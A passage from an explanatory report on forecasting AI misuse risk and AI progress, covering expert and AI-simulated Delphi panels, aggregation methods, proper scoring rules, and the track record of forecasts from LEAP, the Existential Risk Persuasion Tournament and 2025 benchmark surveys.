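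A conventional 95% confidence interval around that average runs from about 35% to 81%. Even this is too narrow, because it treats the five people as independent. Each group had settled on a shared line of argument, so the pilot is closer to two observations than to five. If one member of Group A had been in Group B and adopted its view, the median would have dropped from 70% to 38%.

A panel this small can't establish that the true figure lies between 40% and 65%, but it offers weak evidence that specialists expected such a model to help criminals, since all five put the chance above the baseline. The pilot's most useful result is the reason for the disagreement. Murray and colleagues point out that building more contest problems wouldn't settle whether such problems resemble real attacks, so they recommend uplift studies instead.

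The experts also asked how good the company's defences were, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the task reliably or had solved it only once. Several had based their answers on different assumptions. SaferAI's later method addresses reliability by specifying that a model "can solve" a task if it succeeds more than nine times out of ten, and that it mostly fails at anything harder.

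### Nine experts and many more questions

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025) describes a much larger exercise, which covered every factor in a ransomware attack on a small company, from the number of attackers to the damage. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine accepted. A full set of answers meant 50 estimates per person, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of AI ability, all with a range and reasons, though the researchers skipped factors that already had at least an 85% chance of success without AI. The experts worked in their own time, met for an online workshop where superforecasters questioned their reasoning, and then answered again. SaferAI says that completing one such model can take experts up to a month of part-time work, so those who accept may well differ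 from those who decline.

The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark task became harder, while their disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same. Some of the difference may come from the scale, because a probability can't exceed 100%, whereas one expert can say that attacks will double and another that they will rise twentyfold. The experts may also have been less sure how much an advanced model would increase the number of attacks.

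Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their answers were far from the group's, as they arguably should if they respect their colleagues' judgement. The correlation ran from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with a mean of 0.38. Some experts evidently took little account of being outliers. Because an outlier may be right, this measures how experts treat disagreement, not their accuracy.

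Because a month of expert time per model is too much to repeat often, the researchers also tried simulated experts. They gave the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 descriptions of five cybersecurity specialists and had it answer as each of them. Its probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its quantity estimates were often lower, by as much as 70%. Such errors compound because the risk model multiplies its factors. If the estimates for the number of attackers, the attacks per attacker and the damage per attack were each 70% too low, the estimate of total damage would be about 37 times too low. In the actual comparison, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts'.

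The simulated experts agreed with one another more than the humans did, possibly because all five were the same AI model given different descriptions, so their estimates weren't independent. They also sometimes expected less help from a model that could solve a harder task, which is inconsistent if that model can also solve all the easier ones. SaferAI nevertheless relied on simulated experts for most of its nine attack scenarios, with one human specialist checking for implausible values. In seven of the nine, the estimated risk was higher with the AI of the time than without it. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

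### Panels run entirely by AI

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) automated the whole Delphi procedure. Five AI panellists with different professional backgrounds give estimates and reasons, another AI model summarises these without naming the panellists, and the panellists then revise their answers.

Nobody knows the true chance that a criminal group succeeds, so Lorenz and Fritz first tested the panels on something checkable. They hid one AI agent's score on a cybersecurity benchmark and had the panel predict it from the other agents' scores and descriptions. Across three benchmarks, panels running on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other agents. The estimates became useless when the researchers removed the names of the agents and the benchmark, which shows that the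 panels used knowledge about the agents. But the test only covered predicting benchmark scores, and Group B had objected that such scores provide little information about crime.

Lorenz and Fritz then reran both SaferAI studies. In the pilot, the GPT-5.1 panel differed from Group A by an average of 5 points, while the two human groups differed by 16.6. The Claude panel's estimates were even higher than Group A's. SaferAI's own simulated experts had given estimates closer to those of the more cautious human group. An AI panel can't settle the disagreement between the two groups, because its estimates depend on which model it uses and how it is set up.

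The rerun also gives a reason to distrust agreement within an AI panel. In the first round of the ransomware study, panellists running on the same AI model differed by 2.4 points per task, but after seeing the summary they differed by only 0.5. Panellists with the same description but different AI models differed by 4.8 points at first and still differed by 4.4 at the end. Lorenz and Fritz therefore recommend judging uncertainty from the first-round answers and from differences between AI models.

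The strongest argument for AI panels is that they can be rerun cheaply whenever new evidence appears, while few organisations could afford to reconvene human experts that often. Lorenz and Fritz also reran a study in which glaciologists had estimated how much melting ice sheets would raise sea levels. When they added observations published after the original study, the GPT-5.1 panel's median estimates fell by 11% to 28%.

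### Framing and anchoring

A framing effect is a change in an answer caused by how the question is asked. Lorenz and Fritz found a clear case in the ransomware study. The briefing said that 30% of victims pay and that those who do pay an average of $550,000. When asked about the size of the ransom, four of the five AI panellists in each panel multiplied the two numbers and started from $165,000, the average over all victims. The human experts had started from $550,000, the average over those who paid. The two groups disagreed because they had read the question differently. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded it to say which amount they meant, the GPT-5.1 panel's estimates came within 6% of the human median.

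Survey publishers can also misread their own questions. The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of its expert panel to predict how the panel would later judge AI progress. If a member answers 25% for "rapid" progress, that is the share of the panel they expect to choose "rapid", not the probability they give to rapid progress. According to comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its report after critics pointed out an error related to this framing.

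Anchoring is the tendency to start from a given number and adjust too little. SaferAI gave the experts in its pilot a baseline of 25%. On the easiest task, all seven final estimates were between 25.5% and 30%, including one from an expert who had first said 75%. This may reflect anchoring, or the experts may have been right that a model of such modest ability adds little risk. To tell which, the researchers would have had to give some experts a different baseline, such as 10%, and see whether their estimates of the added risk changed.

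The baseline would matter even if nobody anchored on it. Suppose the true chance of success without AI was 5%, and the experts were right that the models of the time helped. If the help adds five percentage points, the chance doubles to 10%. If it multiplies the odds by the same factor as a move from 25% to 30%, the chance rises to only 6.3%. The pilot's answers don't show which of these is correct.

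Leaving out the baseline would probably cause worse problems, because each expert would invent their own. Supplying one still doesn't guarantee consistency. One expert in the larger study apparently ignored the baseline for attackers without AI and gave an estimate for AI-assisted attackers that was a third of it.

The order of questions can also anchor answers. Some of the pilot's participants said that seeing the tasks from easiest to hardest inclined them to raise their estimate each time. The researchers could have shown different people the tasks in different orders, but five usable answers were too few to measure the effect. People also anchor on their own first answers. In the reef study, the typical participant changed only three of 13 best guesses after the discussion.

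### Conditional forecasts

SaferAI's experts estimated what criminals could do if a model had a certain ability, without saying how likely such a model was. This is a conditional forecast, the probability of one event assuming another has happened. Developers need such forecasts so they can decide what a test result would mean before they have any reason to want a particular answer.

In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute used conditional forecasts to ask whether AI that automates AI research would speed up progress. Their pilot survey included ten superforecasters and eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting. The main question was whether some two-year period before 2029 would bring at least as much progress as the six years from 2018 through 2023, which would be three times the pace. The survey measured progress in "effective compute", which is how much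 more computing power developers would have needed to match a newer model if they had kept using older methods. If a new model uses twice the computing power and methods that are twice as efficient, effective compute has grown fourfold.

The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. Both groups then forecast again, this time assuming that AI systems outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. Their medians rose to 20.5% and 18%, which closed most of the gap. Assuming that AI systems beat humans on a benchmark of day-long research tasks made little difference to either group's forecasts, since many forecasters already expected that to happen by 2027.

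An expected result can't change a forecast much, because the chance of A given B can't exceed the chance of A divided by the chance of B. If a forecaster gives acceleration a 20% chance and is 90% sure that AI will pass a test, their forecast of acceleration can't rise above about 22% after AI passes. A developer that wants a test to inform its decision should therefore choose one whose result forecasters can't already guess.

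Conditional forecasts also make it possible to check whether a forecaster's answers are consistent. Suppose a superforecaster gives a 30% chance that AI will master month-long projects, an 18% chance of acceleration if it does, and an 8% chance of acceleration overall. Her chance of acceleration if AI doesn't master them should then be about 3.7%. If she says 10%, at least one of her answers is wrong, and she can work out which before anyone relies on them. The check doesn't work on a group's medians, because the median answer to each question may come from a different person.

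The survey asked about four extreme events, including unprecedented changes in energy use and disasters on the scale of COVID-19. The experts' medians were above 18% for all four, while the superforecasters' were below 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates when they assumed a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, but the gap remained. They may have been imagining different scenarios, since the experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that human-level AI had arrived, while the superforecasters were divided on that. METR calls some of the group figures fragile because participants disagreed by several orders of magnitude.

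### Combining the answers

An aggregate forecast is one forecast computed from many people's answers. Suppose three people estimate the chance that a model will provide dangerous help at 1%, 5% and 40%. Their mean is 15.3% and their median is 5%. A third option is the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so the three answers become 0.0101, 0.0526 and 0.667. The cube root of their product is 0.0708, which converts back to a probability of 6.6% (0.0708 ÷ 1.0708).

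The same three answers therefore give a combined forecast between 5% and 15.3%, depending on the method. A developer that adds safeguards at 10% would add them if it used the mean, but not if it used either of the other methods. How much the combined forecast changes when one person revises their answer also depends on the method.

| Answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
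| 1%, 5%, 40% | 15.3% | 5% | 6.6% |
| 1%, 5%, 80% | 28.7% | 5% | 11.4% |
| 0.01%, 5%, 40% | 15.0% | 5% | 1.5% |

The mean depends mostly on the highest answer, and it hardly changes when the lowest answer drops from 1% to 0.01%. The same drop cuts the geometric mean of odds by more than three-quarters, and an answer of exactly zero would make it zero whatever the other answers were. This sensitivity to low answers is a serious weakness for rare catastrophes, because few people can meaningfully distinguish one chance in a hundred from one in ten thousand.

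An advantage of the geometric mean of odds is that it gives the same result whether forecasters update on new evidence before or after their forecasts are combined. Suppose all three forecasters see a test result that is four times as likely if the model is dangerous as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, each should multiply their odds by four. The combined forecast then rises from 6.6% to 22% in either order. The mean of their probabilities rises to 31% if they update first, but to 42% if their forecasts are combined first.

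The mean is the right choice if one of the three forecasters understands the situation correctly and the developer has no idea which, because each then has a one-in-three chance of being right and the overall probability is the average of their answers. The mean also suits decisions about expected harm, since a one-in-three chance that the danger is 40% is worrying even if the other two forecasters are not concerned. The median reduces the effect of a single careless or extreme answer, but also that of a single well-founded warning.

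A median can also be unstable. With an even number of forecasters, it is the midpoint between the two middle answers. If the middle two of eight experts say 1% and 39%, the median is 20%, and one person changing their mind could shift it by many percentage points. This is especially likely when a small panel splits into camps, as the one in SaferAI's pilot did.

In its larger study, SaferAI combined experts' whole ranges of answers. A simulation picked one expert at random, drew a value from that person's range for every factor, calculated the total damage, and repeated the process many times. This avoids mixing one expert's number of attackers with another's damage per attack. Like taking the mean, this method gives the most alarmed experts a lot of influence over the average. The human panel's average total risk was higher than at least three-quarters of the simulated outcomes because a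 few very large outcomes pulled it up.

There is no standard way to combine experts' answers. Hemming and colleagues averaged their groups' answers, METR reported medians, and Lorenz and Fritz used means for single values and medians for skewed quantities. Some protocols also give more weight to people who did well on test questions. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues point out that it doesn't define the term. A developer that chooses its formula after seeing the answers could defend reporting the invented panel's forecast as either 5% or 15%.

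## How forecasts are scored, and when they cannot be

To find out later whether 5% or 15% was the better forecast, the developer needs an outcome that settles the question and a sound formula for scoring the answers.

The most natural scoring formula rewards panellists for misreporting their beliefs. Suppose the developer penalises each panellist by the gap between her forecast and the outcome, counting an event that happens as 1 and one that doesn't as 0. A panellist who believes the chance is 30%, and says so, expects a penalty of 0.42, because she has a 30% chance of missing by 0.7 and a 70% chance of missing by 0.3. If she says 0% instead, she expects a penalty of only 0.30. Anyone who thinks the danger is less likely than not therefore does best by reporting a 0% chance of it.

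A scoring rule is proper if forecasters expect their lowest penalty when they report what they believe. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (Dawid and Musio, 2014) calls a rule strictly proper if every other answer has a higher expected penalty. The best-known proper rule comes from Glenn Brier's 1950 paper on weather forecasting.

### Three scoring rules

The Brier score of a forecast q is (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. If a forecaster believes the probability is p but reports q, her expected penalty is:

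p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

= p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

She can't change the first term of the second line, and the other term is zero only when q equals p.

The logarithmic score is −ln(q) if the event happens and −ln(1 − q) if it doesn't. It is also strictly proper, but it penalizes confident mistakes very differently. The table compares forecasts of 2% and 9%.

| Penalty | Forecast of 2% | Forecast of 9% | Difference |
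|---|---|---|---|
| Brier, event happens | 0.960 | 0.828 | 0.132 |
| Logarithmic, event happens | 3.91 | 2.41 | 1.50 |
| Brier, event doesn't happen | 0.0004 | 0.0081 | 0.0077 |
| Logarithmic, event doesn't happen | 0.020 | 0.094 | 0.074 |

When the event happens, the Brier score depends on how far each forecast was from 100%. The two forecasts were off by 98 and 91 percentage points, so their Brier penalties are similar. The logarithmic penalties differ by ln(4.5), or 1.50, because the second forecaster thought the event 4.5 times as likely as the first did. If the first forecaster had said 0.02%, her Brier penalty would have risen only from 0.960 to 0.9996, but her logarithmic penalty would have more than doubled to 8.5. *Inducing Honest Reporting Without Observing Outcomes* (2013) points out that the logarithmic score has no limit. A single forecast of 0% for an event that happens therefore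 brings an infinite penalty, which no later forecasts can offset.

Over many questions, the two rules disagree less than the table suggests, because a low forecast scores slightly better each time the event does not happen. The 2% forecaster makes up for one miss after about 17 non-events under the Brier score and 20 under the logarithmic score. The choice of rule matters more for rarer events. If the true chance of a disaster is 0.3%, a forecast of 0.01% has a better expected Brier score than a forecast of 1%, although 0.01% is 30 times too low and 1% is only about three times too high. The 1% forecast has the better expected logarithmic score.

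For numerical ranges, organisers score quantiles. A forecaster's 25th percentile is the value she thinks the outcome has a 25% chance of falling below. If t is the level of the quantile (here 0.25), q the forecast and x the outcome, the penalty is t(x − q) when the outcome is above the forecast and (1 − t)(q − x) when it is below. Raising a 25th percentile by one unit adds 0.75 to the penalty if the outcome falls below it and subtracts 0.25 if the outcome falls above. These effects balance on average when the chance of falling below is exactly 25%, so the forecaster again minimises her expected penalty by reporting what she believes.

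Suppose a virologist had forecast the share of novices with AI models who would complete the core tasks in the laboratory trial, giving 15%, 27% and 40% as her 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. The result was 5.2%, so her penalties would be 7.35, 10.9 and 8.7, a total of about 27. A colleague who had said 4%, 12% and 25% would have a total penalty of about 8.7.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly survey of 339 experts, scores probabilities with the Brier score and ranges with this quantile score. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues warn that large prizes for the top performers can remove the incentive to forecast honestly. Suppose ten forecasters believe an event has a 30% chance, and only the best score wins money. If nine say 30%, the tenth can say 0% and win outright 70% of the time. An honest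 answer would give her a one-in-ten chance. LEAP pays experts $2,000 a year for taking part, regardless of their forecasts, and offers prizes on top.

A good Brier score also doesn't necessarily mean that a forecast was useful to a developer. Dawid and Musio show that any decision with known losses produces a proper scoring rule, in which the forecaster's penalty is the loss from acting on her forecast. Suppose a developer adds safeguards only when the forecast probability of an attack is 10% or more. Forecasts of 2% and 9% would both lead it to release without safeguards, and the loss if an attack follows would be the same, so this rule gives them the same score.

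### Calibration, discrimination and the number of real tests

Ines, Tomas and Ruth each forecast whether a model would pass each of ten tests, and it passed five. A fourth forecaster, Lena, said 30% for the five tests it passed and 10% for the five it failed. An analyst can split each person's average Brier score into parts by grouping forecasts that state the same probability. One part, calibration error, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and how often the events in that group happened. Another, discrimination, is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall frequency, so it is high when a forecaster gives different probabilities to the events that happen and those that don't.

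| Forecaster | Forecasts | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 50% for every test | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Tomas | 90% for passes, 10% for failures | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Ruth | 20% for every test | 0.09 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Lena | 30% for passes, 10% for failures | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The Brier score is the calibration error minus the discrimination, plus 0.25, the score anyone would have got by forecasting the overall pass rate for every test. Ines and Lena have the same score, but only Lena's forecasts distinguish the tests the model passed from those it failed. A developer could learn a lot from Lena's forecasts if it knew that her 30% meant "probably yes", but it could learn nothing from Ines's.

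The split needs a lot of data. If a forecaster answers a dozen questions with a dozen different probabilities, each group contains one event, so its frequency can only be 0% or 100%. Even Tomas's whole penalty would then seem to come from poor calibration. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) suggest that an organiser may need 100 or more questions that resolve soon to score individuals reliably.

A dozen questions about AI also provide much less evidence of a forecaster's skill than a dozen independent ones. Suppose a survey asks for the best year-end score on each of 12 benchmarks, and a developer then finds a training method that improves models on all of them. An optimist will beat a pessimist on all 12. If the two were equally skilled and the questions were independent, the optimist would have a 1 in 4,096 chance of winning all 12. If every question depends on that one discovery, and the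 discovery has an even chance of happening, the optimist's chance is 1 in 2.

The approximation that reduced 20 test runs to about seven also works here. If a forecaster's errors on n questions have a correlation of r, those questions are equivalent to about n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. For 12 questions, that gives 3.8 if the correlation is 0.2 and 1.8 if it is 0.5. Adding more questions of the same kind hardly helps, because at a correlation of 0.5 even a thousand are equivalent to fewer than two independent ones. LEAP asks about subjects as different as ride-hailing, electricity use and drug sales, which should lower the correlation, though faster progress in AI would probably raise most of the answers together. Running surveys in different years helps more than varying the subjects, but it takes years to do.

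### Why the record says little about rare harms

Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of an AI-assisted catastrophe at 0.3% a year and another puts it at 1.5%. The first then gives a year without a catastrophe a probability of 0.997, and the second gives it 0.985, so such a year is about 1.2% more likely if the first forecaster is right. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely to be right would, after ten years without a catastrophe, favour the first by odds of only 1.13 to 1, which is a 53% chance.

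Each event-free year favours her forecast by a ratio of only 1.0122, so the record would need ln(20)/ln(0.997/0.985), or about 247 such years, to favour her by 20 to 1. Even if she is right, the chance of 247 event-free years in a row is only about 48%. A single catastrophe would favour her rival by 5 to 1, cancelling the evidence from about 133 event-free years.

Organisers can ask about smaller and more frequent harms instead. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports LEAP's forecasts of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of one by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster 70%. If one forecaster gives a 25% chance of such an event by 2031, another gives 50%, and none occurs, the result favours the first by 1.5 to 1. Reaching the same ratio for the rarer catastrophe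 would take 33 years without one. But the panel mostly expected the smaller events to come from cyberattacks and from AI errors in critical infrastructure, so predicting them well wouldn't show that someone can predict an engineered pandemic.

### Scoring against a later vote

A strict resolution rule can exclude a relevant event. LEAP asked when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds, and the median answer gave a 50% chance by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models, so forecasters who had expected governments to step in soon got no credit, even though they were arguably right.

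An organiser can avoid this by asking a panel to judge, on a date fixed in advance, what has happened. The method assumes that the panel will be able to tell and will report it honestly. If the panel is likely to be wrong, forecasters score best by predicting its mistake. For example, someone who thinks a model gives criminals little help, but expects news coverage to convince the panel otherwise, would score best by forecasting that the panel will call it dangerous. The panel can also change before then. LEAP plans to recruit a replacement panel with the same mix of professions if necessary, but two panels with the same mix may still judge differently.

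LEAP set up its question on AI progress to be scored by a later vote of its panellists. The survey described three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant that can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best human minds and workers. The survey asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would say, in December 2030, that each scenario best matched progress up to then. The average answer was 23% for rapid and 28% for slow. When Murphy and colleagues first released the report on 10 November 2025, the institute misreported the 23% as the average expert's estimate of the chance that the world would be closest to the rapid scenario.

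Critics objected within days. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* points out that someone who expects 30% of panellists to choose the slow scenario should answer 30% whether they are 51% or 99% sure of it. The same answer can also come from very different beliefs about AI. Suppose one expert gives rapid progress a 10% chance, and expects 95% of the panel to vote for it if it happens and 15% if it doesn't. She expects an average vote of 23% (0.10 × 95% + 0.90 × 15%). Another gives rapid progress a 25% chance and expects votes of 80% and 4%, which also gives an average of 23%. A third might think progress will be so ambiguous that about a quarter of the panel will call it rapid whatever happens.

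The institute corrected the report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The corrected figure is still hard to interpret because some respondents may have given probabilities for the three scenarios instead of vote shares. Both add up to 100%, so the numbers can't be used to tell which one a person meant, and at least one superforecaster has said publicly that they answered the wrong question.

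The institute asked about votes because anyone can count them, whereas people may well disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, which would make a direct forecast of rapid progress impossible to score. Critics suggested asking both questions, which would have given readers the experts' own views and the institute something to score. By spring 2026 LEAP was using clearer wording for a similar question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% probability that more than half of panellists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence, which the survey defined in detail, exists. This is a real probability of an event that someone can check, although the event is still a vote.

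### Scoring forecasters against one another

Some scoring methods need neither an outcome nor a vote. In reciprocal scoring, two groups forecast the same question separately, and each person's score depends on how close their forecast is to the other group's median. The idea is that people who can't coordinate will find it easiest to match the other group by aiming for the truth. This works only if the other group is well informed and the two groups don't make the same mistake.

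The laboratory trial illustrates how forecasters who share a mistake can still score well. The 77 people who forecast it typically expected 27% of novices with AI models to finish the core tasks. If an organiser had split them at random into two groups, the groups' medians would probably have been close, and people who said 27% would have scored very well despite being wrong by more than 20 percentage points. A virologist who had seen early results and expected 5% would have scored better by reporting 27% than by reporting her own forecast.

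Peer prediction scores people on how well their reports predict a colleague's report. Suppose two biologists separately test a model and report either "dangerous" or "safe". From earlier panels, the organiser knows that when one biologist finds danger, the other does too 70% of the time, and that when one finds none, the other finds danger 20% of the time. The organiser therefore treats a report of "dangerous" as a 70% forecast that the colleague will say "dangerous", and a report of "safe" as a 20% forecast. Each forecast then gets a Brier score. A biologist who found danger, and trusts her colleague to be honest, expects a penalty of 0.21 if she tells the truth and 0.46 if she says "safe".

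However, if both biologists always say "safe" without looking at the model, each gets a penalty of only 0.04. A biologist with an honest colleague does best by being honest too, but both get a lower penalty if neither looks at the model. The organiser must also know how often two biologists' findings agree, and for a new kind of danger there are no earlier panels to learn this from. In 2025, LEAP's designers listed several methods of this kind but hadn't chosen one. They were running experiments to see which best encouraged accuracy while remaining clear to forecasters.

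Researchers can also test forecasters' skill by asking them to predict their colleagues' answers, instead of scoring the forecasts themselves. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 experts for forecasts about computers with subjective experience, a subject on which there may never be an agreed outcome. Participants also predicted their peers' forecasts, and those predictions can be checked at once. Someone who predicts them well evidently understands the field's opinions, but those opinions could be wrong.

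LEAP will never resolve one of its questions, on how AI's impact by 2040 will compare with that of past technologies, and instead gives prizes for the most thoughtful written reasons. This assumes the judges can tell sound reasoning from fluent writing, but like the forecasters, they have no outcome to check their judgments against.

### Short-run questions as a proxy

Another option is to give more weight to people who have been accurate on questions that have resolved. This assumes that forecasting skill lasts and carries over to the question at hand. The first assumption has good support. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu) studied two seasons of a geopolitical tournament and describes growing evidence that accurate forecasters tend to stay accurate.

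Accuracy on short-run questions is a shaky proxy for accuracy on the questions that matter most. A person may predict next year's benchmark scores well by extending a trend, but that is little help in judging whether a novice could grow a virus or whether a government would respond in time. In one large tournament, forecasters' accuracy on short-run questions was unrelated to their views on long-run risk. The proxy is most reliable when the short-run question resembles the one that matters, so a record on past uplift trials would be more informative than a record on elections, but very few such trials exist.

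Scoring long-run forecasts takes decades. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues began collecting the forecasts used in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* in 1988, added more in 1997, and analysed them in 2022 and 2023. A developer planning a release in three weeks has to rely on whatever track record its panellists already have.

### Conditions that never occur and warnings that work

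A conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition comes true. In its 2026 survey on major risks, LEAP asked experts for the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population. The median expert put the chance by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. At least one of these forecasts will be impossible to score, and both will be if progress is moderate. Since at most one of the two scenarios will happen, no outcome can show how much rapid progress adds to the risk, which is what governments most want to know.

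An unlikely condition also weakens the incentive to be honest. Suppose a forecaster believes that a certain kind of model would have a 10% chance of leading to an attack, but says 40% to get attention. If the condition is certain to occur, the exaggeration adds 0.09 to her expected Brier score. If the condition has a 5% chance of occurring, it adds only 0.0045. The scoring rule is still strictly proper, but the expected penalty for exaggerating is very small.

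A forecast that is conditional on the developer's own decision may not answer the developer's question. A panellist might give a low chance of harm "if the company releases the model" because she assumes the company would release it only after reassuring tests. Her answer is reasonable, but the company would be wrong to take it as evidence that releasing the model now is safe. The company should specify in the question what evidence it has at the time of release, so that panellists don't have to guess.

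A forecast that prompts people to prevent an attack can score badly even if it was correct when made. Suppose a panellist says there is a 30% chance that someone will use a new model in a biological attack within a year. The developer believes her and adds filters that cut the chance to 3%, and no attack follows. Her Brier penalty is 0.09, while a colleague who said 2% has a penalty of 0.0004. The colleague scores better, even if her warning was correct and prevented an attack. If the developer had asked for the chance of an attack given a release without filters, it would discard both forecasts because that release never happened. The panellist would then avoid the penalty but get no credit for her warning. The closest thing to a test would be to see what happened after another company released a similar model without filters.

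Forecasters can also account for how people will respond to a warning. In LEAP's survey on major risks, some forecasters expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before anything could kill 10% of the population. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of such a catastrophe at 20% if governments do not act and 1% if they do, and is 90% sure that they will. Her forecast is 2.9% (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20%). If governments took that low figure as a reason not to act, the risk by her estimate would be 20%.

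## The record on test scores and risk classifications

Forecasts of test scores mostly avoid these problems. The results are usually known within a few years, and a warning that models will do well on a mathematics test doesn't make them do worse. Most of what researchers know about the accuracy of AI forecasts therefore comes from benchmarks, along with a few questions about how OpenAI would classify its models' risks.

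### A tournament from before ChatGPT

The longest record comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change from 169 superforecasters and domain experts. The institute rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accuracy, to learn whether people who disagreed could change one another's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, and the institute published the scores that September. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities each group gave to four AI outcomes.

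| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

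If these figures are the probabilities each group gave to a result at least as good as the actual one, a well-calibrated forecaster's should average about 50%, because outcomes would land above her median as often as below it. Both groups averaged far less than that.

The domain experts were closer than the superforecasters, but four questions are too few to show how much better they were. If the questions are independent, the outcomes favour the experts' probabilities by about 65 to 1, the product of the four ratios (21.4/9.3 and so on). But all four outcomes depended on language models improving faster than people expected. If that was one surprise rather than four, the evidence is closer to the typical single ratio, a bit under 3 to 1.

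The Olympiad result is also weaker evidence of bias than it looks. Forecasters predicted the year in which AI would win gold, so the question could resolve by mid-2025 only if AI had won by then. If AI had progressed more slowly than everyone expected, the question would still be open and nobody would have counted the forecasts as overestimates. The three benchmark questions were about scores and could have revealed errors in either direction.

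The same people were too optimistic about green technology, so a general reluctance to expect change doesn't explain the errors. For hydrogen made with renewable electricity, the superforecasters' median forecast for 2024 was $4.50 a kilogram and the domain experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The superforecasters expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 0.32 million tonnes that year, and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million.

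Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Yet individual participants did not beat two mechanical rules, one assuming that nothing will change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There is weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

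The no-change rule did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen. It would have done terribly on a benchmark with rapidly rising scores, so its record doesn't justify a developer assuming no change in AI. The trend rule is a more serious rival, although it also benefited from questions about slow-moving variables such as energy costs.

The correlations between participants' accuracy on these questions and their views on catastrophic risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. But this was not a strong test, because many of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI, and luck in the accuracy scores would make any real correlation look smaller.

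### Five benchmarks in 2025

Forecasters did much better over the single year 2025. In the AI Digest survey, respondents predicted what the best scores on five benchmarks would be at the end of the year. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which sharply raised the best existing scores on two of them. Epoch AI compares the median forecasts with the outcomes.

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | After o3 | Median forecast | Outcome |
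|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning problems) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking-contest tasks) | 35% | no change | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | no change | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

On RE-Bench, the code a model starts with scores 0 and a human expert scores 1. Four of the five median forecasts were too low, but two of those were almost exactly right. If each median had an even chance of being too low and the questions were independent, at least four of the five would be too low 19% of the time, so the survey alone is poor evidence that forecasts are biased in one direction.

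The forecasters' one clear miss was Cybench, where they expected a gain of 27 points and models gained 47. Epoch AI read explanations from a few dozen respondents and found that many had wrongly expected laboratories to hide high scores, while some had called the benchmark hard without extending its trend. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, reviewing her own answers on the blog Planned Obsolescence, attributed the final score to Claude Opus 4.5, which solved 32 of the 39 tasks that Anthropic had set up.

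Forecasters overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified. They argued that developers train their models specifically to do well on it, and that benchmark scores approach the maximum quickly once they pass 50%. Epoch AI thinks these arguments were right and is puzzled that scores didn't get closer to 90%. One clue is that all the models Epoch AI had run had, between them, solved 87% of the problems. The median forecast of 88% therefore required a single model to solve about as many problems as all of those models combined.

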